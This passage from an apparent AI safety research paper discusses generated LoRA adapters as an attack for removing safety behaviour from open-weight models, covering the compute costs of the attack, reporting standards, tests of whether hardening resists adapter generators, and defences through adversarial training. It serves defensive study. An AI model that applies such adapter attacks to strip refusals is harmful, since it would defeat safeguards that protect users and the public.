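As before, C_meta is the compute used for meta-training, N is the number of adapters and c_gen is the compute used to generate one. For someone who wants one adapter, Doc-to-LoRA's 960 GPU-hours of meta-training are far more than the 34 GPU-hours O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Spread over 10,000 adapters, the meta-training comes to less than six GPU-minutes each, and someone who downloads a finished generator does no meta-training, so a single number can't describe all three cases. For ordinary fine-tuning, C_meta is zero and the training compute replaces c_gen, so the same format works for both methods.

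A few other details would make such reports easier to compare.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Amount of harmful data used | A generator might need only the user's own document |
| Harmfulness and general ability after the attack | A model that has lost its abilities may comply but be little use |
| Number of attempts, and whether the result is the best or the average | The best of 96 edits can look far worse than one |
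| Every kind of change tested, including those with no training steps | Resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to other methods |

To find out whether hardening affects generators, researchers could meta-train the same generator on a hardened model and on the original version of that model, using only harmless data, and compare how long the training takes and how often the adapted models refuse. They should also try the original model's generator on the hardened version. The two models' matrices are the same size, so the adapters would fit, and if they still worked, the hardening would have added no work for the attacker.

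Developers could also include generated adapters among the attacks they simulate in training. Yang and colleagues found that adapters generated from different documents resemble one another much more than separately fine-tuned ones do, which might give a defense a common pattern to learn. But the defense would probably protect best against the generator used in training, and an attacker with enough computing power could build another.
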